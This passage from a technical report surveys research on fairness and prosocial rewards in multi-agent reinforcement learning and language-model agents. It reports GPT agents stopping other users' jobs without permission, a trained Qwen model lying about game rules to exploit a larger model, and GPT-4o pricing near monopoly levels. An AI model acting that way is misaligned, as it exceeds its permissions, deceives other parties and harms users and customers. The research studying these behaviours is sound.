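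|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.75 | 13% | 13% |
| Partner's payoff counted fully | 0.38 | 38% | 72% |
| Guilt 0.5 | 0.55 | 25% | 41% |
| Envy 1 | 0.86 | 8% | 4% |
| Guilt 0.5 and envy 1 | 0.71 | 15% | 17% |

Making one agent altruistic triples the chance of escaping the coordination trap. That agent's average return after learning rises from about 3.13 to 3.38, and its partner's rises by the same amount. While learning, however, the altruistic agent earns 0 instead of 3 in every round in which it hunts stag alone.

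The theorem also guarantees that the pair ends up hunting if v is high enough. The required level is (m − g)/(c − g), which is below 1 only if foraging earns a higher reward when the partner hunts. In our stag hunt a hare is worth 3 either way, so the guarantee requires an agent that ignores its own reward completely. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly avoid values of v above 0.5, because an agent with such a value may learn behaviour that lowers both its own reward and the total.

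### From the payoff table to larger games

Peysakhovich and Lerer first tested policy-gradient agents in a game where each agent got 2 points for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and they varied the payoff for hunting alone. An agent does better by hunting only if its partner is likely enough to hunt. By their formula, giving the partner's payoff the same weight as the agent's own (v = 0.5) halves that threshold in this game, from 0.75 to 0.375 if hunting alone loses 2 points. Prosocial agents reached the better equilibrium more often than selfish ones, and making one agent prosocial was almost as effective as making both prosocial.

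A single prosocial agent had less influence in most larger groups. Five agents played on a network, each choosing one action to use with all its neighbours. Making one agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt if that agent was at the centre, connected to the other four, but had little effect if every agent was connected to every other.

Altruism did not help agents coordinate in the weak-link game. Each of five players chose an effort from 0 to 5 and received A times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. Everyone does best if all choose 5, but even all-prosocial groups coordinated poorly when A was high. This may be because raising effort from 4 to 5 rarely helps early in training. It helps only if all four other players have chosen 5, which happens once in 1,296 rounds on average if they choose at random. An agent that weighs its own reward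 and the group's average equally would need A to be above 777 for that step to be worthwhile.

The remaining tests used games with many steps, in which agents learned from images of the board:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, an agent earned 1 for a plant, and both agents earned 5 if they reached the stag together. An agent that reached it alone lost points.
- In a game called Harvest, unrelated to the apple game, a young plant gave 1 point to the agent that picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents.
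- In Escalation, agents earned 1 each for every step they took together onto a marked square. If one agent broke the streak, the other lost points in proportion to its length.
- Escalation Pong applied the same idea to the Atari game, with a reward for each hit and a growing penalty for the player whose partner missed the ball.

Prosocial training generally raised the agent's own payoff, but the effect depended on how easily the agents could discover the better policy by accident. Making one agent prosocial helped in Harvest, where random behaviour often leads to a mature plant and the partner can then learn to wait. It helped little in Markov Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. During early exploration, that agent usually meets the stag alone, so it learns to stay away even if it is prosocial.

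Peysakhovich and Lerer list two further drawbacks. Adding other agents' rewards makes the training signal noisier, as in the lazy agent problem, and an agent does better to train selfishly if its partner adapts too little to learn to hunt. Their evidence is also about altruism, since their agents value the partner's reward regardless of who is ahead. The table above suggests that guilt would have a similar but weaker effect and envy the opposite effect, but they tested neither.

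Agents can also escape a coordination trap by becoming less cautious. In a stag hunt with many steps, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports team returns near 60 for agents with low risk aversion, which settled on stag, and near 20 for highly risk-averse agents, which settled on hare. The agents that settled on stag lost much more when their partners behaved unpredictably.

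### Why the result does not extend to the prisoner's dilemma

The theorem depends on the condition h > c, which makes hunting the partner's best response once it expects the agent to hunt, even if the partner is selfish. In our prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting against a cooperator yields 5 and mutual cooperation yields only 3. A prosocial agent with v = 0.5 cooperates whatever its partner does, so a selfish partner learns to defect against it. The prosocial agent then earns 0, whereas a selfish agent in its place would have earned 1.

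If both agents are altruistic, the prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt, in which they can still get stuck in mutual defection. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, shows that this depends on whether fear or greed is the stronger motive. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points and mutual defection gives each 2, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Fear, the loss avoided by defecting against a defector, is 2 points, and greed, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, is 1. If each agent gives its partner's payoff half the weight of its own, cooperating is better only if the partner cooperates with probability greater than 2/3, so both mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable.

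In the report's usual prisoner's dilemma, where greed is worth 2 points and fear 1, the same half weight instead makes each agent prefer to cooperate if its partner defects and to defect if its partner cooperates. There is no trap, but the agents still have to settle which of them will cooperate.

Hashidate also finds that when agents are unsure how altruistic their partners are, a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can both exist, even if the agents' estimates are correct. If agents doubt their estimates enough, cooperation can collapse even though the estimates would support it. The agents' altruism alone is therefore not enough to predict whether they will escape a coordination trap.

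### How much self-interest agents can keep

A prosocial agent takes a risk on how its partner will respond. Agents can remove that risk if they all agree to share their rewards. In Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. They define a game's self-interest level as the largest s that still resolves the dilemma, meaning that cooperating is each agent's best choice whatever the others do. This is a much stronger requirement than making mutual cooperation stable.

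In our prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 5s by defecting, so cooperating is better only if s is below 0.6. Against a defector, it gets 5(1 − s) by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so s must be below 0.8. The self-interest level is the smaller of these two limits, 0.6.

This matches the earlier guilt weight of 0.4, since guilt and sharing affect an agent in the same way when it is ahead. Guilt left mutual defection stable, but sharing does not, because a lone cooperator now receives 40% of its partner's 5 points. An inequality penalty instead lowers the reward of an agent that is behind.

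Our stag hunt is harder to resolve. An agent that hunts stag alone receives 3(1 − s) from its partner, which for any s above zero is less than the 3 it would get from hunting hare. Even if the agents split everything equally, both equilibria remain and the threshold is 3/8. Willis and colleagues exclude such games from their definition because hunting stag alone lowers the total from 6 to 3. In their stag hunt, two hare hunters get 1 each, so agents can keep up to two thirds of their rewards and still resolve the dilemma.

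The share of its reward that each agent can keep while cooperation remains worthwhile usually falls as the group grows. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the others gain 3 points in total, that share is 75% for two agents and 33% for seven. In a larger group, each of the others gains less from an agent's cooperation, so each has to pass on a larger share of its reward to make cooperating worthwhile for that agent. If each agent's action affects only one other agent, and each can choose who receives the reward it passes on, agents can keep 75% in a group of any size.

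### Measured levels in Cleanup and Harvest

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for a game with thousands of steps. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the level by training agents. They started with selfishly trained policies, which made cooperation harder to reach, and then lowered in stages the share each agent kept. The estimate is the largest share at which the total return was not significantly worse than the best they found.

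The table shows average totals for seven agents over five runs. For example, an agent that keeps 25% of its reward gives 12.5% to each of the six others, so it counts another agent's reward half as much as its own.

| Share kept | Weight on each other agent, relative to own | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 4,613 |
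| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 4,289 |

The self-interest level is estimated at 0.29 to 0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 to 0.29 for Clean Up. Under equal sharing, each agent would keep only 0.14 of its own reward. In both games, agents trained at the self-interest level also did better than agents trained on the total reward. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' half-weight results in Clean Up. Willis and colleagues likewise suggest that a stronger personal incentive makes credit assignment easier.

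A further test gives some evidence of a trap. Agents that had first learned the game alone then learned to cooperate even when they kept a share slightly above the estimated level. Agents that started from selfish policies and kept the same share had significantly lower totals. The outcome therefore seems to have depended on the starting policies, as in the stag hunt, although the training schedules also differed.

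Sharing did not improve results in Externality Mushrooms, a game where five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, and a green one gives 2 points divided among everyone. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. Agents trained with all five players from the start ate almost only red mushrooms. Agents learned to eat green ones when training began with one player and added the others gradually. Any one agent could have gained by switching alone, so the problem was a failure to learn, not a coordination trap, and changing the agents' preferences was the wrong remedy.

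The self-interest level reveals little about fairness. In a recorded Clean Up run, one agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. Suppose the other six harvest equally. If the agents really exchange rewards, each keeping 25% of its own and splitting the rest equally among the others, the cleaner receives 12.5% of the total and each harvester 14.6%. If the exchange exists only in the training objective, the cleaner gets nothing. The total is the same either way, but the arrangement is worthwhile for the cleaner only if the rewards are really transferred.

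### Language models serving different users

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied coordination among language-model agents that share a resource. In some runs one agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In others each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The four settings were a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, and group orders or bookings made by personal assistants.

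The table shows how close each arrangement came to the best possible outcome, first for Claude Opus 5 and then for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Setting | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Merge queue | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

In the personal-assistant setting, the coordinator's final order or booking respected one user's particular request about twice as often as the team's.

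This is evidence for central coordination, and only indirectly for a shared objective. Unlike the team, the coordinator has everyone's requests in one place and full control over the resource, and it also serves the whole group. The experiment did not train any agent to be fair or reward any agent for an even outcome.

Most of the failures do not look like coordination traps either. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. An idle agent could probably have helped its own user by submitting jobs, so doing nothing was not its best response. In the personal-assistant setting, the agent that made the final booking had nearly always been sent the relevant request, but it often committed before receiving it.

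Practical changes closed much of the gap without altering whose interests each agent served. Clinic agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call. Their success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinator's. For the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to maximise the value of the group's work. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator. This comes closer to testing a shared objective, but the leader also gave the team direction it had lacked.

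The study measures fairness in the computing-budget setting by how evenly outcomes were spread across users. Opus 5 spread them more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models. The GPT agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Yet episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, probably because some of the affected jobs were less valuable. Paliskara and colleagues propose training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users, but have not yet tried it.

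## Whether fairly trained agents hold up with unfamiliar partners

In most experiments so far, researchers trained a group of agents together and then measured the returns of that same group. In practice, agents will often meet partners that somebody else trained for a different purpose. Calling an agent "robust" can mean that it keeps its return when its partners change, that selfish partners can't exploit it, or that it continues to share evenly when conditions change.

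Resisting exploitation, cooperating with willing partners and sharing rewards evenly are separate properties, and an agent can have one without the others. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects is impossible to exploit, but with a partner that would have reciprocated cooperation, it earns about 1 a round instead of 3. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 a round with that partner and 0 with a defector. Two agents that always defect earn equal but low rewards.

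One argument is that fairness helps by exposing agents to more varied situations in training. Partners that all have the same preferences tend to behave alike, so an agent that trains only with them never learns how to treat anyone else. An agent whose partners range from competitive to generous meets more kinds of situation. Training on the worst-off agent's return may help for a similar reason, because the objective depends on whichever agent is behind and the group cannot ignore situations in which one member does badly. Researchers do not seem to have tested this with unseen partners, and the instability Xu and colleagues found at high fairness exponents suggests it would be hard to do well. The evidence on varied preferences comes from two older experiments.

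### Populations with mixed preferences

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for splitting rewards between itself and the others. They express the split as an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others get everything. Training subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to the gap between the actual and target angles. A 45° target is therefore a form of equitable training, while a 90° target is extreme altruism.

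Each population had 30 agents, and five played together in each episode. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches and a patch dies when agents eat its last apple. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows collective return, with equality (1 minus the Gini coefficient) in brackets.

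| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Identical | 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Identical | 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

In the identical altruistic populations, most agents worked for the others and a few collected nearly all the rewards. The mixed populations averaging 75° shared rewards much more evenly, and in Cleanup they also earned over three times as much. Across all averages, the median agent earned more in mixed populations than in identical ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). McKee and colleagues take this as a sign that mixed populations learn more general policies.

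However, the experiment did not include an identical population at 75°, so the gain in Cleanup could come from the average preference instead of the mixture. Both kinds of population share only one average, 45°, and the mixture made little difference there. In HarvestPatch, the mixed populations earned 98 points more, but their returns had a standard deviation of 236. The agents also played only within their own population, so the experiment did not directly test how they would cope with unfamiliar partners.

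### Unseen partners in Melting Pot

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested agents with unfamiliar partners. They used Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games that comes with ready-made partners for evaluation. They first trained a set of partners with preferences ranging from slightly competitive to strongly altruistic. They then trained a new agent among these partners, purely on its own reward, froze its policy, and tested it with Melting Pot's own partners. In the two-player games, these included agents that always cooperate, agents that always defect, and agents that copy the other player's previous move (tit-for-tat).

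The games included versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in which agents collect resources before each encounter. Another was based on Chicken, where an agent does best by being aggressive towards a peaceful partner and giving way to an aggressive one. The table gives average scores, scaled so that the worst agent in each test gets 0 and the best gets 1. The last column shows the scores of ordinary selfish agents that had trained with one another.

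| Game | Trained among mixed preferences | Trained among selfish partners | Ordinary selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.660 |

Training with a mixed group of partners gave the best result only in the stag hunt, and by a small margin. In that game, selfish partners all learned to hunt hare, so an agent that trained with them always hunted hare too. The mixed group included both stag and hare hunters, so the new agent learned to hunt stag mainly with partners that also hunted stag.

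In the prisoner's dilemma, the mixed partners either cooperated or defected regardless of what the other player did. Defecting is the best reply to both, so the new agent learned to defect against everyone. It then did badly with tit-for-tat partners, which would have rewarded cooperation. To learn that cooperating benefits it, an agent needs some training partners that respond to how it treats them, not just generous ones.

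In Externality Mushrooms, training with partners of different skill levels helped more than training with partners of different preferences. When Madhushani and colleagues trained agents among partners saved at early, middle and late stages of the partners' training, the score rose from 0.612 to 0.846 with selfish partners and from 0.619 to 0.764 with mixed partners. The agent itself was selfish in all these tests, so the results show what an agent gains from training among social partners, but not whether its own fairness would help it.

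### When fair agents disagree about fairness

Two agents can both be fair and still fail to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies bargaining problems, which are games with several good equilibria that the players rank differently. Moving from one of these equilibria to another helps one player and hurts the other, unlike escaping a coordination trap.

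Their smallest example has two players who want to attend the same concert.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach has the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player 2 instead of 1. Under proportional fairness the two concerts tie because their payoffs have the same product (4 × 1 = 2 × 2). The best plan by that criterion is to toss a coin that both players can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average and raises the product to 4.5. Bach ranks above Stravinsky when the fairness exponent κ is below 1, and the order reverses when κ is above 1.

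Suppose player 1's developer trained it to maximise the total payoff, and player 2's developer trained it to help the worse-off player. Player 1 chooses Bach, player 2 chooses Stravinsky, and both get nothing. This can happen even when neither agent favours itself. If the developers had swapped rules, player 1 would choose Stravinsky and player 2 would choose Bach, so both would get nothing even though each chose the option that is better for the other.

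Agents can also fail to coordinate when their developers use the same kind of rule but weight fairness differently. Suppose both developers score each outcome as the total payoff minus β times the gap between the two payoffs. Bach then scores 5 − 3β and Stravinsky scores 4, so the choice switches at β = 1/3. An agent with β = 0.3 would go to Bach, while one with β = 0.4 would go to Stravinsky.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the fair outcome under any reasonable standard, so this problem does not arise. In a symmetric version of the concert game, with payoffs of 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, a fair coin toss between the concerts is acceptable under every rule that treats the players alike.

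Stastny and colleagues tested trained agents in four games: the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated version of the concert game above, Coins, and a bargaining version of Coins. In the bargaining version, the players can pick up one kind of coin only by reaching it together, and it always benefits one player more than the other. Another kind goes to a single player. Taking only the joint coins gives the highest total payoff, but a rule that penalizes inequality lets the disadvantaged player take some single-player coins as compensation.

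Some of the agents used LOLA. Others used a form of tit-for-tat for long games, which trains a cooperative policy to maximise a chosen welfare function and a second policy to punish the partner. The agent follows the cooperative policy until its partner departs from it. The welfare function was either the total return or the total return minus a penalty for inequality.

In the ordinary dilemmas, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the two bargaining games, performance fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and sharply when their welfare functions differed. The table shows scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining version of Coins. A score of 1 means the best result by at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 means a complete failure to cooperate.

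| | Second agent: total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| First agent: less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First agent: either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Cooperation collapsed (0.12) when the first agent cared only about the total and its partner disliked inequality, but it barely suffered (0.92) when the roles were reversed. This would make sense if the joint coins favour the first agent. A partner that dislikes inequality then takes coins as compensation, which the first agent treats as defection and punishes. With the roles reversed, the first agent would tolerate compensation, but its partner never takes any.

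The agents marked "either" use norm-adaptive policies, the remedy Stastny and colleagues propose. Such an agent accepts more than one welfare function. If its partner seems to be following a different one that it also accepts, the agent picks again at random, and it punishes only behaviour that none of its welfare functions would permit. Making just one agent adaptive raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was.

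But a flexible agent ends up following a stubborn partner's rule, which can lower its payoff, as in the concert game. If both agents are flexible and equally likely to settle on either concert, the average payoffs after they settle are as follows.

| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

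Each developer does best with a stubborn agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is stubborn. Choosing how flexible to make an agent is therefore a game of Chicken. A flexible agent loses less when its partner honestly disagrees about what is fair, but partners also gain by refusing to compromise with it. Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing on a rule before deployment, but Stastny and colleagues assume that they do not. They also assume that each agent knows its partner's reward function, which will often be false in practice.

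### Language models trained on shared rewards

Hughes and colleagues found their guilty agents easy to exploit, and training on the players' total reward can also make language models easy to exploit. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on three two-player games. They compared training on the model's own reward, training on the sum of both players' rewards, and a method called Advantage Alignment.

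The most demanding game, Trust-and-Split, requires the players to communicate. In every round, each player privately receives a rock, paper or scissors hand. The players split ten coins, which are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. They exchange messages and then each say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests.

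If the player who values the coins more always gets them all, each player averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for everything, they split the coins equally and average 27.5 each. A player who always asks for everything from an honest cooperator averages 52.5 and leaves the cooperator with 25. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. Asking for everything gains a player only 2.5 points a round, whether the partner cooperates (greed) or also asks for everything (fear), but when both do it, each averages 22.5 points less than if both had cooperated.

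Even so, selfish training led to mutual defection. The table gives average rewards per round over eight training runs.

| Agent's training | Partner's training | Agent's reward | Partner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed reward | Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed reward | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
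| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

When both players trained on the summed reward, each scored about 22 points more than under selfish training. But a developer who controls only one agent would do better to train it selfishly, whether its partner is cooperative (50.6 points instead of 49.9) or selfish (27.5 instead of 17.5). The cooperative agent that scored 17.5 also fell short of the 25 points an honest cooperator would have averaged, so it gave away more than cooperation required.

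Advantage Alignment trains an agent to respond to how its partner treats it. In place of the agent's own advantage A₁ at step t, it uses

A₁ₜ + βγ · A₂ₜ · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁ₖ, summed over earlier steps k.

Here A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the extra term (this β is unrelated to guilt). If recent steps have gone well for the agent, the sum is positive and training encourages actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, the sum is negative and training encourages actions that hurt the partner. The formula contains no fairness term, but the resulting agents behaved much like tit-for-tat players.

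Compared with being selfish themselves, Piche and colleagues' reciprocating agents lost only 1.3 points against a selfish partner and gained 11.6 points when the partner was a copy of themselves. At those rates, the developer benefits from this training if slightly more than one partner in ten is a copy and the rest are selfish. But Piche and colleagues always paired agents from the same training run. Reciprocating agents trained separately might misread each other, as the tit-for-tat agents did in the bargaining game.

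Training was also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy behaviour, and when Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

In a harder test, a selfish model trained against a frozen one. A selfish Qwen model learned within about 50 training steps to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning. Sometimes it lied about which hand wins, for example by saying that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish model found that cooperating earned it the most.

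Results were similar in Split No-Comm, a simpler game without messages. A fixed cooperator earned 68.3 against a player that always asked for everything, while that player earned 141.7. Advantage Alignment agents earned 82.0 against the same player and held it to 86.5. They also exploited fixed cooperators, earning 134 to the cooperators' 102.7, so an unconditionally generous agent can earn less than even a mostly cooperative partner.

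### Moral training in new games

In an earlier experiment, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024, *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*) used moral rewards to train Gemma2-2b, a very small model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then tested it on four other games with payoff tables. One reward was utilitarian (the sum of both players' payoffs), and others penalised breaking a moral rule. The main results cover the models' choices and how far they fell short of the moral ideal, but not what each player earned. However, the utilitarian model cooperated whatever its opponent had done, so a selfish opponent could exploit it.

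*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the moral behaviour generalises. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that moral training can encourage cooperation but also make models easier for selfish agents to exploit.

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) tested models on a task further from the training task. They fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on worked solutions to simple economic games, one to maximise its own payoff and the other to weigh its payoff against a Kantian concern for what would happen if everyone acted the same way. They then had the models set prices in a repeated market with two sellers.

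| Model | Prompt that hints at collusion | Prompt that stresses competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above the competitive price |
| Self-interested | Moderately above the competitive price | At the competitive price |
| Moral | Slightly less far above it | Well below it |

The competitive price in this game is the Nash equilibrium. Sellers cooperate with each other by keeping prices high, and the moral model did this least. That is good for customers, but two sellers that both price below the equilibrium usually earn less than they would at it. The moral model behaved consistently across prompts, yet in this game that meant lower returns for the agents. Whether moral training raises an agent's own return therefore depends on whose interests conflict in the new game.

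### Fairness under changed conditions

An agent can also keep its return while its fairness breaks down. Most fairness training acts only on the situations that agents meet during training. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, built a search for episodes in which a trained team shares its rewards badly. They measure fairness with Jain's index,

(Σᵢ xᵢ)² / (N · Σᵢ xᵢ²),

where xᵢ is agent i's reward over the episode. It is 1 when all N agents earn the same and 1/N when one earns everything. If two of three agents share the reward equally and the third gets nothing, it is 0.67.

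FairTest starts from ordinary episodes and repeatedly selects those that a classifier predicts to be unfair or in which the agents' choices are uncertain. It also returns to a random step of an episode, changes the agents' positions and speeds, and lets the policies continue. The tests used three-agent teams in navigation, foraging and predator-prey tasks. Each team had learned with QMIX, which splits a team's expected return among its members, or with IQL, in which each agent learns separately. The table shows the number of unfair episodes per test run. Each method had an official limit of 18,000 episodes.

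| Task | Random testing: IQL, QMIX | FairTest: IQL, QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 84, 96 | 1,127, 1,055 |
| Foraging | 4,702, 4,707 | 20,592, 19,403 |
| Predator-prey | 883, 433 | 4,523, 1,931 |

In random testing, which does not search for unfairness, it occurred in about 0.5% of episodes in navigation, 2% to 5% in predator-prey and 26% in foraging. These rates are rough, and they are not directly comparable because the thresholds differ between tasks.

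FairTest's failure counts are not failure rates, because it deliberately searches for bad episodes and can produce many variations of the same one. In foraging, it also reported more failures than the number of episodes allowed, so it must have counted episodes beyond the limit, and the comparison with random testing probably makes it look more effective than it is.

A side experiment suggests that changed conditions alone did little harm. In predator-prey, an unguided version of the search found 908 unfair episodes with IQL, compared with 883 for random testing. With QMIX, it found 441, compared with 433. Most of the guided search's increase over random testing came from choosing which episodes to run. The teams' fairness was therefore not especially fragile, but a deliberate search could find weak points in it.

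These teams were trained for return, not fairness, so the results do not show whether equitable training would remove the weak points. It would be useful to run the same search on teams trained with a fairness method such as SOTO or FCGrad and on teams trained with total reward. The comparison would also need to include each agent's return, because Jain's index, like the Gini coefficient, ignores how much the agents earn.

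For agents that keep learning after deployment, conditions also change when the extra reward stops. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) used an outside program to reward and penalize learning agents so that they would cooperate, then switched it off. Cooperation lasted in some games but needed continuing incentives in others, although the incentives required shrank over time. One likely reason for the difference is that mutual cooperation is stable for selfish agents in a stag hunt but not in a one-step prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a fairness bonus would have to continue as long as the agents keep learning.

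## When agents have different roles or abilities

In most of the games so far, the agents were interchangeable before training. An agent that earned more than the others had usually taken more apples or left the cleaning to someone else, so unequal rewards were a reasonable sign of unequal cooperation. This no longer holds when agents are rewarded at different rates or differ in power or role.

*Fairness over Equality* uses a prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the problem. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers. Player 2 has an earlier conviction, which adds five years to its sentence whatever the players do.

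| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| Player 1 defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

Each player still serves one year less by defecting, and both still do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. But if player 2 defects while player 1 cooperates, player 2 serves five years and player 1 serves three, so someone who compared only their prison terms would mistake the defector for the victim.

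Ordinary inequity aversion pushes these two players in opposite directions. Player 2 is always behind, so only its envy matters. By defecting, it serves one year less and narrows the gap by three, which raises its gain from 1 to 1 + 3α, where α is the envy weight. Player 1 is always ahead, so only its guilt matters. By cooperating, it serves one year more but narrows the gap by three, so it always cooperates if its guilt weight β is above 1/3. Player 1 then cooperates while player 2 defects, and player 1 serves three years, one more than if both players had been selfish.

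The paper's remedy is to compare each player with its own range of outcomes, using

(payoff − worst payoff) / (best payoff − worst payoff).

Player 1's payoffs range from −3 to 0 and player 2's from −8 to −5, so the table becomes symmetric.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.67, 0.67 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33 |

With scaled scores, players that behave alike score equally, and a lone defector is ahead by 1, whichever player defects. The scaled scores enter only the inequality penalty, so the rest of each player's reward still depends on its actual sentence. Defecting against a cooperator shortens the defector's sentence by a year but adds a guilt penalty of β, so mutual cooperation is stable once β reaches 1. This is equivalent to β = 1/3 on the original scale, because a gap of 1 on the new scale represents three years.

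The scaling works perfectly here because player 2's payoffs are player 1's minus five. It works less well in another game, which the paper reproduces from an experiment with people. In that game, mutual cooperation gives player 1 a payoff of 10 and player 2 a payoff of 13, and mutual defection gives them 7 and 6. A lone defector gets 13 if it is player 1 and 15 if it is player 2, and a lone cooperator gets 2. After scaling, the payoff for mutual cooperation is 0.73 for player 1 and 0.85 for player 2, so player 1 would still envy a partner that cooperates as fully as it does.

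### Three pursuers and one evader

Agents with identical abilities can also end up in unequal roles. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022) trained three pursuers to catch an evader that moves away from them by a fixed rule. The evader's speed was 1, and the pursuers' shared speed fell from 1.2 to 0.4 during training. A pursuer faster than the evader can catch it by chasing it, but at speeds of 1 or below the pursuers have to work together.

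When only the pursuer that made the catch received the reward, the team's success rate dropped quickly at pursuer speeds of 1 and below. When all three pursuers shared the reward, they kept catching the evader even at half its speed. They did this by dividing the work, with two pursuers driving the evader towards the third, which made most of the captures. The setup did not determine which pursuer would become the capturer.

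Grupen and colleagues measure fairness by how much a capture reveals about which pursuer made it. With three pursuers, the score would be 0 if each made the same number of captures, about 0.66 bits if one made 80% of them and the others 10% each, and 1.58 bits if one made them all.

This measures who is credited with captures, not how much reward each pursuer received in training. Under shared reward, every pursuer received the full reward for each capture, so the two herders lost nothing by helping. The arrangement is unfair only if credit for a capture goes solely to the pursuer that makes it, a standard that ignores the herders' work even though the capture depended on it.

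### Equivariant policies

To spread the captures, Grupen and colleagues required all three pursuers to use the same policy. The joint policy is then equivariant, which means that if two pursuers swap places, they also swap actions. In symbols,

π(σ·s) = σ·π(s),

where s is the state, π is the joint policy and σ is any reshuffling of the pursuers.

They prove that such a policy spreads captures evenly. Because the pursuers follow identical policies, their joint policy is equivariant. If the pursuers also have the same abilities and every arrangement of them is equally likely at the start, then each chase is as likely as the same chase with the pursuers' names swapped. Each pursuer is therefore equally likely to make the capture.

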